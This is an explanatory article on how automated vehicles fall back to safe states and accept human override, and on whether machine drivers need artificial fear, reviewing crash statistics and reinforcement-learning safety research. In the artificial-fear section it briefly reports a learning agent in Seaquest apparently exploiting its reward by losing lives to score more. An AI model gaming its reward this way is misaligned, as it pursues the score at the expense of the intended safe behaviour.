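# Safe fallback behaviour and human override in autonomous machines

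## Basic ideas of fallback and override in machine drivers

An automated driving system, or "machine driver", is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is on. Its parts can break, the weather can worsen, and its software can make mistakes, often when nobody is at the wheel. Engineers therefore give the system a safer behaviour to fall back on, and they usually give a person a way to override it. Aircraft, drones and factory robots have similar arrangements. Cars are a good first example because they can respond to a problem by stopping, the obvious remedy, but stopping on a road is sometimes dangerous.

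Suppose a driverless car is carrying one passenger towards a junction at 50 km/h. Sixty metres from the junction, a forward sensor fails. The traffic lights ahead are dark because of a power cut, a situation driverless taxis faced in San Francisco in December 2025. The car covers nearly 14 metres every second, and at a moderate braking rate of 3 metres per second squared it needs about 32 metres to stop. It therefore has roughly two seconds to start braking at that rate if it is to stop before the junction.

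The car can carry on if its other sensors cover the same view well enough. It can slow down. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 8 metres, and makes any crash milder, though the driver behind may not expect it. It can stop, either before the junction or, much worse, in the middle of it. Or it can signal for a person, in the driver's seat or in a control room miles away, who will need time that the car may not have. The right choice depends partly on what has broken. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a preprint on the design of driverless vehicles, points out that after some faults the car must be able to keep driving in a reduced way, while after others it only needs to be able to reach a stop.

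Who may overrule the car's choice varies with the vehicle and the law. With ordinary driver assistance, the driver can overrule the car by braking. People have much narrower powers over a driverless taxi in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for fully automated vehicles, provides for an onboard or remote operator who may ask the system to begin a stopping manoeuvre. The operator may not drive, and the system controls the steering and brakes throughout. A passenger who grabs at the controls might only end the trip, since Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list violent intervention by occupants among nearly thirty reasons for a car to take itself out of traffic.

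### How a machine driver drives

A machine driver works in four stages, which repeat many times a second. In perception, the software turns raw data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects, such as a van 40 metres away, a kerb, or a traffic light with no lamp lit. In prediction, it estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. In planning, it picks a path and speed that avoid those estimated positions and obey the traffic rules. In control, it turns the plan into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

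The dark junction causes problems at every stage except control. An unlit signal is hard for the cameras to detect, and the software must distinguish a signal that is off from the absence of a signal. Prediction normally relies on the lights, since cross traffic facing red will probably wait. Without them, it is hard to predict whether each approaching driver will yield, yet the planner still has to find a gap in the traffic. Control is as easy as usual, which is part of the problem because the car can carry out a bad plan smoothly.

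European law divides the same work slightly differently. Its 2022 text separated operational functions, which run over milliseconds, such as keeping in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, from tactical functions, which run over seconds, such as choosing a gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped those time scales and describes a tactical function as the capability to perceive the surroundings and to plan, decide on and execute manoeuvres. Neither definition mentions prediction, although choosing a gap in cross traffic requires some guess about what that traffic will do.

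Each stage uses the output of the one before it. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction does not estimate where the cyclist will go, and planning does not try to avoid them.

### The operational design domain

Developers build a machine driver for particular conditions, called its operational design domain. The European definition covers weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A domain can be very narrow. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the examples of one feature for heavy traffic on controlled-access motorways and another for a single marked-off city centre. This iTeh Standards text is the international equivalent of J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, from the engineering association SAE International. By stating the domain, a developer "makes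 a promise to the public", according to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a commentary on J3016 on the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's website.

The developer decides whether the junction with the dead signal lies inside the system's domain. If the engineers have trained the system to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, and have tested it, this is ordinary driving. If they have not, the car has reached the edge of its domain. The distinction can be fine. Kröger and Brettin list incorrect signalling among the limits of the domain, but roadworks with special signalling among the problems inside it.

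When a car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, it must either begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is driving that aims at a safe stop, or hand over to a person who is ready to drive, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sets out. The car must first detect that it has reached the edge, and its sensors can be wrong about this. Under the 2026 European rules for automated parking, a car that only seems to have left its domain, because its position fix drifted for a moment, may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside.

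### Who must act when the machine cannot

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). This section uses the levels to identify who must act when the machine cannot continue, although people often read them as a ranking of how clever a car is. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer several levels. It also describes the role a person is meant to have, not what they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver.

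At Level 2, the car steers and sets its speed, but for safety purposes a person is still driving. The UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, make drivers responsible at all times and require them to monitor the road and the system permanently. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. At the dark junction, the driver has to notice the lights and brake without waiting for a prompt.

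At **Level 3**, the machine does all of the driving. The person may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving within a set time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives two examples of when this may happen, a motorway that is about to end and a snowstorm. According to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the person must also respond to failures in the vehicle and determine whether and how to stop it.

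Some level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but this does not make them level 4. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, explains that a level 3 system cannot guarantee such a stop everywhere in its domain, and that being able to drive does not imply being able to perform the fallback. If the person fails to respond, the car's best remaining option may be to stop in its lane.

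**Level 4: the machine.** Here the system must by itself reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-known example. A person may still get a prompt to drive, but the reason for it has changed. On Smith's site the difference takes one line per level: at level 3 you will need to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", at level 4 only in order to reach your destination. A passenger asleep at level 4 may end up stranded but should not end up in a crash on that account. (Level 5 puts the same duty on the machine and removes the limits of the domain.)

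The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade body, says that a level 4 driver is "not allowed to intervene". That description fits a taxi without pedals but not Smith's explanation, which includes level 4 features in cars that people can also drive. The level determines who has to act, but not whether anyone else may.

### Three sources of trouble

**A component breaks.** For example, the machine loses a sensor. European law defines a fault as an abnormal condition, and a failure as part of the system no longer working as it should because of a fault. Broken parts are often the easiest problem to catch, because a dead sensor stops sending data and a simple check can detect this. A sensor whose readings slowly become inaccurate is harder to catch.

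**Conditions may fall outside those the car was designed for.** Every part works, but snow is falling on a car built for dry roads, or the lights are out. The car can identify such a condition only if its designers anticipated it and gave the car a way to measure it. Kröger and Brettin have a separate category for reasons that the designers never considered, including combinations of events "beyond imagination". Even then, a car may detect that something is badly wrong and stop.

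**The machine misjudges without detecting its error.** Every part works and the conditions are within the domain, but the software labels the dead signal as a lamp post, or a cyclist as a shadow, with high confidence. Such errors can involve even the most ordinary things on the road. The European law covers malfunctions under "functional safety" and hazards that arise without any fault in the system under "operational safety". Its first examples of the latter are false and missed detections.

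An unnoticed misjudgement is the hardest of the three for any fallback to handle, because a fallback needs a trigger. The international definition in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) gives two triggers, a breach of the operational design domain and a system failure that affects the driving. An unnoticed misjudgement is neither, so a level 3 car sends no takeover request, a level 4 car begins no fallback manoeuvre, and both drive on as planned. If some other fault did trigger a stop, the car would choose where to stop using the same mistaken picture of the road.

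An opinion piece in Skeptic, favourable to driverless cars, describes two episodes in which Waymo's cars appear to have misread a situation. Waymo issued a recall after finding a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and then drive on. Officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update. In 2026 Waymo also recalled 3,871 vehicles after some entered closed motorway construction zones, with 13 incidents and no crashes. The article mentions no broken part in either case. The school bus problem is the clearer example because a car that slows has presumably detected something and then misinterpreted it, but we cannot tell from second-hand accounts what the software had registered.

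The available remedies are partial. Software can estimate how uncertain its labels are and slow the car when uncertainty is high, but this doesn't help when it assigns low uncertainty to a wrong label. A second sensor of a different type helps when the two disagree, but not when both miss the same thing. A person who is watching may also see what the machine has missed.

Regulators can also set requirements for how the car behaves, whatever the cause of a problem. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft UN rule, quotes requirements that the system detect and respond to relevant objects, cause no collision, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. A system that failed to detect a cyclist would breach these requirements even if nothing had triggered its fallback. But the draft sets no numerical performance requirements,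 so much will depend on how strictly authorities interpret it.

UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted global rules requiring machine drivers to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The legal instrument for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement will take longer, because the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July that runs to the end of January 2027.

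### Three terms and two questions

A *fallback* is what a person or the machine does when a fault occurs or the design conditions no longer hold. A *cautious default* is the lower-risk action a machine takes when it is unsure and has no specific instruction. An *override* occurs when one party, human or machine, replaces the other's control decision.

A cautious default, a fallback and an override could all occur at the dark junction within a few seconds. Slowing down because the car's forecasts of the cross traffic are poor is a cautious default. Heading for the kerb because the lost sensor leaves the car unfit to continue is a fallback. If the car had started to cross and a remote operator ordered it to stop, that would be an override, even though the car would still work the brakes. A machine can also override a person, as when automatic emergency braking slows a car while the driver is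 pressing the accelerator.

A human driver also has a body that a crash would hurt, which presumably keeps most people careful. A machine driver has no such body, so the first question is whether it needs a motive like self-preservation, meaning a motive to keep itself intact or running, to avoid reckless action. An action is reckless if its expected benefit does not justify its expected harm to anyone. There is some reason to doubt that the machine needs such a motive, since the motive would not make it brake any sooner for a cyclist it had failed to detect. The second question is what engineers can build to prevent reckless action without such a motive, and how well it has worked on real roads.

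## Does caution in human drivers come from self-preservation?

The case for giving a machine driver something like self-preservation starts from an observation about people. It has three premises.

1. Fear of being hurt is a main reason why human drivers are not reckless.
2. A machine driver has no such fear.
3. Nothing else in the machine does the work that fear does in people.

If all three are true, a machine driver will be reckless unless its designers give it an analogue of fear.

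*Are Self-Driving Cars Too Rational?* (Lomberg, 2018), a trade column, gives a popular version of the worry. It describes a Waymo car that detected another car running a red light from its right. The Waymo car calculated how much it had to slow down to miss the other car, and slowed by that much, where most people would have braked hard. Lomberg thought the passengers were probably terrified, and attributed the difference to the car's lack of fear. The car did avoid the crash, but whether it drove recklessly depends on how much room it left for error, which the column does not report.

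Few people would dispute that a machine driver has no fear. Some researchers have built robots with a fear signal, a number that rises with predicted danger and changes what the robot does, but a driverless taxi does not fear a crash. The other two premises are more doubtful, and the meaning of "reckless" is less clear.

### What recklessness means for a machine

Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence. A driver who sees children on a crossing and speeds up is reckless, while one who should have seen them but did not is negligent.

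If this test is taken literally, a driverless car could mount the pavement every day without being reckless in law, because nobody knows how to check whether a car is conscious of a risk, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. The argument for artificial fear would then fail only because of how recklessness is defined. The functional definition avoids this problem because it weighs expected (probability-weighted) benefit against expected harm and does not depend on what the car is conscious of.

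Suppose that overtaking on a blind bend saves ten seconds and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a head-on crash that kills two people. A person who does this once will almost certainly not crash. If each car in a fleet of a thousand did it ten times a day, the fleet would kill about two people and save about 28 hours of travel every day.

Whether a car is reckless also depends on whose estimate of the harm we use. It makes more sense to use the harm a competent driver would expect from the same view of the road than the car's own estimate. If a car labels a cyclist as a shadow and drives on, its estimate of the harm is zero, so using that estimate would wrongly make a car less reckless the worse its perception was. A competent driver would expect harm, so by that standard the car is reckless, although the standard also covers some of what the law calls negligence.

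### How much of careful driving is fear?

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about what keeps drivers careful. The Finnish researchers Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers feel no risk most of the time. In their account, drivers learn to keep certain margins, such as the distance to the car in front, and hold them by habit. The wish to arrive sooner or to show off pushes them to drive faster. They feel fear only when a margin becomes too small, and then they slow down. Fear also weakens with experience, so a driver who has often followed too closely without crashing stops finding it frightening.

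Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, gave felt risk a larger role. His 1982 theory of risk homeostasis compares the driver to a thermostat. Each driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what they stand to gain and lose by driving fast. When the road feels safer than the target they speed up, and when it feels more dangerous they slow down. If the theory is right, a safety device that leaves the target unchanged should not reduce crash losses in the long run, because drivers will respond by taking more risks.

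In 1986 Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, compared the theory with crash records and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for it and much against it. US road deaths per mile fell by more than 90% between the early 1920s and 2000. Wilde could reply that his theory concerns risk per hour or per head, not per mile, but deaths per head also fell substantially after about 1970. Critics also say the target is hard to measure independently, so a defender can explain almost any result by saying the target moved.

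The weaker idea, that drivers respond to felt risk to some degree, has held up better. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned it into a working controller. Their model lays a field over the road ahead. At each point, the field gives the driver's belief about how probable an event is there. The model multiplies this by the consequence of the event to get the perceived risk:

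perceived risk = sum over all points of (probability × consequence)

The controller then steers and changes speed to keep the total below a threshold. Suppose a parked van has a consequence of 100, in arbitrary units, and the driver puts the probability of hitting it at 0.02, so the perceived risk is 2. If the threshold is 1.5, the car must move over or slow down until the probability falls below 0.015. Kolekar and colleagues tested the model in simulations, some of them with human drivers, and found that its predictions agreed with reported human behaviour in seven kinds of situation, including curves, overtaking and oncoming traffic. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* used a related model of two drivers merging and found that changing a driver's risk threshold made that driver more aggressive or more conservative.

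These models fit what drivers do, but that isn't evidence that the drivers were frightened. The models also pose a problem for the argument, because a computer can run them. The simulated driver has no body, yet it still leaves room for the van because somebody has given it a consequence to avoid and a risk threshold. The consequence could just as well be an injury to a pedestrian. So even if human caution works by keeping felt risk below a limit, a machine can copy the mechanism without having anything of its own to lose.

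### Drivers who protect themselves at others' expense

Reckless driving is a problem mostly because it endangers other people. A driver's fear for their own safety protects those people only when the driver shares the danger, as in a head-on collision between two cars but not when a car hits a pedestrian. If self-preservation were the main restraint on drivers, protecting drivers better from injury should make everyone else less safe.

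The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in the United States had responded to better protection by driving less carefully. Federal rules of the 1960s had required carmakers to install seat belts, collapsible steering columns and other protection. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the rules, and used it to predict what later rates would have been without them. The actual rates were about as high as predicted. He also found signs that pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead.

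His critics attacked the prediction, which the rest of his argument depends on. Leon Robertson objected that the analysis did not properly separate vehicles covered by the rules from those that were not. John Graham and Steven Garber later showed that, with reasonable changes to the form of the equation, the result became a large number of lives saved. In a 2003 study of US seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants, and they found no significant increase in deaths among other road users. Full compensation therefore looks unlikely, but these studies do not rule out a small amount, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

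A study by Aschenbrenner and Biehl in the 1980s compared a Munich company's taxis that had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking, with otherwise similar taxis that did not. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years. Those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hidden sensors in twenty of the cars recorded more extreme braking in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as passengers, who did not know which brakes a car had, also noted sharper cornering and more conflicts with other traffic in the cars with anti-lock brakes.

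The behavioural results are the strongest part of the study because the observers did not know which cars had anti-lock brakes. The accident totals are harder to interpret. Anti-lock brakes may do little to prevent the kinds of crash that taxis have in city traffic, in which case the drivers had no added safety to offset by driving less carefully. The drivers also knew which brakes they had, and all worked for one company in a trade where faster trips mean more fares.

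In his book *Target Risk*, Wilde describes a fourth year of the Munich study, when the company began charging drivers part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with particularly bad records. Accidents then fell considerably in both groups. The new rules applied to every driver, so there was no comparison group, and the fall may have had other causes. But the drivers were in no more physical danger than before, and the most likely explanation is that they drove more carefully to protect their pay.

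Fear restrains some driving. People slow down on ice, and few would overtake into the path of a lorry. But it is much less clear that fear is a main reason drivers avoid harming others. A machine motivated only to protect itself would have less reason to avoid a pedestrian than a lorry, because a pedestrian would do far less damage to it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued, contrary to the case for artificial fear, that a machine with no need to protect itself can take more care of others.

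### Can a machine driver be accountable?

Human drivers also fear prison, lawsuits and the loss of their licence. A machine driver fears none of these, which seems to support the claim that nothing in the machine replaces fear as a source of caution.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed a legal substitute. The law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver did something that would be negligent in a person, such as running a red light, a court could find it had breached that duty, and the manufacturer would pay. An injured cyclist would only have to show how the car drove, as in an ordinary claim against a person, and would not have to prove a software defect, which can require expensive experts and access to the code.

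Such a test looks at what the car could have done, as well as at who broke the rules. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives the example of a driverless car in a crash with someone who ran a red light. The other driver is to blame. But if the driverless car detected the danger and had time to stop, and did not stop, it fell short of good defensive driving. (This is close to the situation in Lomberg's column, where the car slowed down enough.)

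Liability affects a car's behaviour only through the company, which decides how the car brakes. The company can also change every car in the fleet with one software update, whereas each human driver has to learn the lesson separately. Companies have a good deal to lose besides damages. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) attributes the closure of driverless programmes to two notorious crashes, one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a later one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

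The more serious weakness is that a company can compare costs across its whole fleet. If a dangerous behaviour leads to few claims and is expensive to fix, the company may decide to pay the claims. A frightened driver at a junction does not usually make this calculation. Managers who knowingly left the behaviour in place could be criminally liable, since they, unlike the car, can consciously disregard a risk.

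Liability therefore gives designers a reason to build caution into a machine, but does not itself make the machine cautious. The safeguard they add can be as simple as a speed limit that applies whenever the view is blocked. The claim that nothing replaces fear as a source of caution is true of machines whose designers have not yet added such a safeguard, and has to be argued case by case for the others.

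### Crash rates without fear

If a lack of fear made machine drivers reckless, those already on the road should crash often. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion.

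Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while about half of all crashes by human drivers never reach the police. The researchers therefore read each report, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and included the uncertain cases in the count. This left Waymo with 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The paper was still a preprint when IIHS published it in July 2026.

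Waymo's peer-reviewed 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers. Waymo has since published figures to June 2026 using the same method, but no journal has reviewed them.

| Source and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
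|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, with injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, with injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, with serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two results for injury crashes are nearly the same in percentage terms, but the human crash rates they use differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the difference to about 74%. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the size of the difference, but most of it would remain if only this adjustment were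 removed.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated across several companies that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less frequent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole difference.

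There is not enough data to say much about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so a driver exactly as deadly as humans would have a one in three chance of recording none. Waymo does not yet report a separate result for deaths. The data on cyclists are also limited. The IIHS researchers counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be well below the human one or more than three times as high. Waymo's overall advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and there was none in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

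Rear-end crashes are better evidence of the machine's own conduct, because the car behind is usually the one that should have left more room. Waymo's rate of running into the car in front was 91% below the human rate, although this is based on only two crashes. Jang looked at more serious rear-end crashes across several companies and found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang found no sign in the rear-end data that abrupt braking by driverless cars was causing more crashes from behind, which would make this ratio look better than it should.

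Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers owes little to its cars being newer. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for the latest human-driven cars. The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more useful here, but nobody records how many miles they drive. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh says that Waymo's cars do not get distracted or drunk and, "to our knowledge, they don't speed". Part of their advantage may therefore come from avoiding the lapses during which fear doesn't protect human drivers either.

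Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that a machine driver must be reckless without an analogue of fear. Planning software in these cars commonly assigns a penalty to a predicted collision and avoids paths where the penalty is high. A defender of the conclusion could count this as an analogue of fear, but that would make the conclusion very modest, because engineers already build in such penalties without giving the car any wish to survive.

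Lack of fear does not by itself make a driver safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that, like Waymo's, has no fear. In simulation and on a test track, it showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The comparison with people is rough because test conditions differ from public roads, but the gap is very large. Waymo's record therefore applies only to its own system, in the places where it has driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

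A low average can also hide reckless driving. Koopman imagines a country where every car is driverless and road deaths have fallen from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He does not expect this to happen. His real examples are milder and include driverless cars passing stopped school buses, which adds to the crash figures only if a child steps out and is hit.

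## Artificial fear and vulnerable robots

A collision penalty in planning software is at most a very limited analogue of fear. Several research groups have tried to build a closer one, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells the program which action was correct, so if it learns from reward alone, it has to crash before it can learn to avoid crashing.

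### Fear as a learned penalty

Letting a program crash in a simulator so that it learns is tolerable if the crashes eventually stop, but Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that they may continue. Once the program performs well, it has few new crashes to learn from and the old ones drop out of its recent experience, so its behaviour can drift back towards them. A car that learned this way might keep hitting pedestrians occasionally, because it would need recent collisions to learn to avoid them.

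Their remedy was a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that the present situation will end in catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on a permanent store of the moments before every past catastrophe, so it does not forget them. The main program then learns from a lower target:

target = reward now + best reward expected later − λ × (probability of imminent catastrophe)

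The number λ sets how heavily fear counts. In one test, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary learner still fell off occasionally, however long it trained, while learners with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The warning has to come early enough for the machine to act on it. When Lipton and colleagues set a similar program to balance a pole on a moving cart, some runs went badly because the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall, so they widened the warning window to 20 moves. A car that needs 32 metres to stop has the same problem if its fear signal rises only 10 metres from the obstacle.

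Lipton and colleagues also proved that the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible behaviour spends a fraction ε of its time in danger. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. This guarantee is harder to use on a road, because Lipton and colleagues define danger as being a few steps away from a possible catastrophe. A car on an ordinary two-lane road is in that position whenever another car comes the other way.

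A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty. In the Atari game Seaquest, the program with the fear model scored more points than the ordinary one but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspected that it had found a way of playing in which losing lives helped it score more.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, took their measure of danger from people's fingers. Four drivers each steered a car around a simulated maze for about 20 minutes while wearing a pulse sensor. When people are startled or anxious, blood moves away from the skin and the pulse wave shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead, and made the prediction part of the reward:

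reward = λ × (progress on the task) + (1 − λ) × (predicted pulse size)

A large pulse means a calm driver. Suppose driving fast earns 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for calm, while driving slowly earns 0.4 and 0.7. If λ, the weight on progress, is 0.25, driving slowly scores higher, at 0.625 to 0.35. If λ is 0.9, driving fast scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.43. In the experiments, intermediate values such as 0.25 worked best, and the car learned faster and with fewer collisions than with the task reward alone. With λ = 0, the car earned nothing for progress and barely moved.

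The pulse signal also worked better than a simpler reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had learned about more than distance. McDuff and Kapoor used the drivers' pulse as data on which situations are risky, and stressed that they were not trying to mimic biology. The data covered only some risks, because the maze consisted of walls and ramps, and drivers had no other people to worry about.

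Later work borrowed more openly from the brain. He, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, modelled their fear signal on the amygdala, a brain region that can trigger defensive reactions to threats. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe the method as training two programs together. One drives and learns to collect reward while keeping the total fear signal under a limit. The other learns to disturb the driving in the way that raises this signal most, so the driving program gets plenty of practice in bad situations.

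He and his colleagues report that their system could "perform comparably to 30 certified human drivers" across various dangerous scenarios. Comparing the system with people is more useful than comparing it with other software, but thirty drivers is a small sample, and results from chosen emergencies do not show how often the system would crash per mile of ordinary driving.

### How SAGE decides to hand over

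In these designs, fear changes what the car learns. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), a system that also uses fear to trigger a fallback while the car is driving.

SAGE contains several neural networks that each predict what will follow from an action the car is considering. Each one predicts where the car and the traffic around it will be, and how probable a safety violation such as a collision is. The average of the predicted probabilities is c. Each network also gives a margin of error for its prediction, and the average of these margins, scaled to be comparable with c, is σ. The fear signal is a weighted sum of the two:

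F = βc + (1 − β)σ

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. If β = 0.6, c = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, then F = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. Slightly more than half of this comes from the system's uncertainty, so a car's artificial fear can result mainly from its inability to predict a scene.

Whether 0.38 is high enough to act on depends on how surprising the road has been. At each step, SAGE compares the situation its networks predicted with the one the sensors then report. Hu and colleagues call the size of the error "curiosity", though "surprise" would be a plainer name. The more surprise there has been, the lower the threshold τ:

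τ = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is recent surprise on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as ρ rises. On a familiar road ρ is near 0 and the threshold is near 0.5, so the car keeps driving itself when the fear signal is 0.38. After a run of bad predictions the threshold falls to 0.3, and the same signal switches control to a fallback controller, which Hu and colleagues call the expert. With these numbers, the switch happens once ρ passes 0.6. The expert then keeps control for a short time so that small changes in the signal do not cause repeated switching.

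SAGE also learns from each handover. It stores the expert's actions and trains the car to imitate them, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than the car's own. Training also penalises fear, and the penalty grows automatically whenever average fear is above a target.

The formulas leave two gaps, both involving confident errors. First, surprise can lower the threshold only as far as τ_min, so if the networks confidently predict a safe road, with c and σ both at 0.05, F is 0.05 and the car drives on, however wrong its recent predictions have been. Second, σ averages the margins the networks report, so it can stay low when several networks confidently contradict each other. Hu and colleagues accept that the fear signal may be badly calibrated when sensors degrade or a scene is very unusual, and they do not present SAGE as a guarantee of safety. The usual protection is fixed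 limits and separate safety monitors, which do not rely on the car's own estimate of danger.

### What the driving tests found

Hu and colleagues based their main test on short traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded and published. They used 400 scenes for training and kept 100 for testing. In the "normal" version of a scene, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. In the "adversarial" version, the software changes those paths to make dangerous encounters more common, for instance by having a car cut in sharply. The results below are averages over five training runs with different random starting points.

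| Method | Collisions, normal test scenes | Collisions, adversarial test scenes | Average speed, adversarial test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| Fear-neuro-inspired learning | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

In the adversarial scenes, SAGE crashed less than a third as often as the standard learner and drove about 5% slower, so its lower crash rate did not come from driving very slowly.

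It is less clear how much of the improvement came from fear, because SAGE was the only one of the three methods that had an expert to teach it. The expert in this test was another driving program, not a person. Hu and colleagues had trained it separately by standard reinforcement learning, apparently with the same algorithm as the standard learner that crashed in 43.8% of the scenes. They do not report how often the expert crashed, or whether it could still take over during the tests.

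The penalties differed as well. The basic reward deducted 10 for leaving the road and 1 for a collision, the same amount the car gained for one unit of forward progress. SAGE treated either event as a far larger loss, worse than anything the car could gain by taking the risk. A comparison with a standard learner given a suitably large collision penalty would have separated the effect of the fear signal from that of the larger penalty.

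Another limitation is that the simulator gives the car a summary of its surroundings free of the errors caused by rain on the lens or by software that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow. A program also chooses the other vehicles' paths, and real drivers might react differently to a car that brakes or swerves. The collision rate of 13.2% cannot be converted into crashes per million miles, because it comes from scenes altered to be dangerous.

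Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE outside the simulator, but only on a small wheeled robot indoors. The robot reached its goal in all 80 trials across four obstacle courses, moving at less than half a metre per second. A conventional path planner succeeded in every trial with fixed obstacles but in only 18 of 40 with a moving one. When the moving obstacle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but over nine rounds of practice the robot learned to steer behind the obstacle instead. This is encouraging, although 80 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

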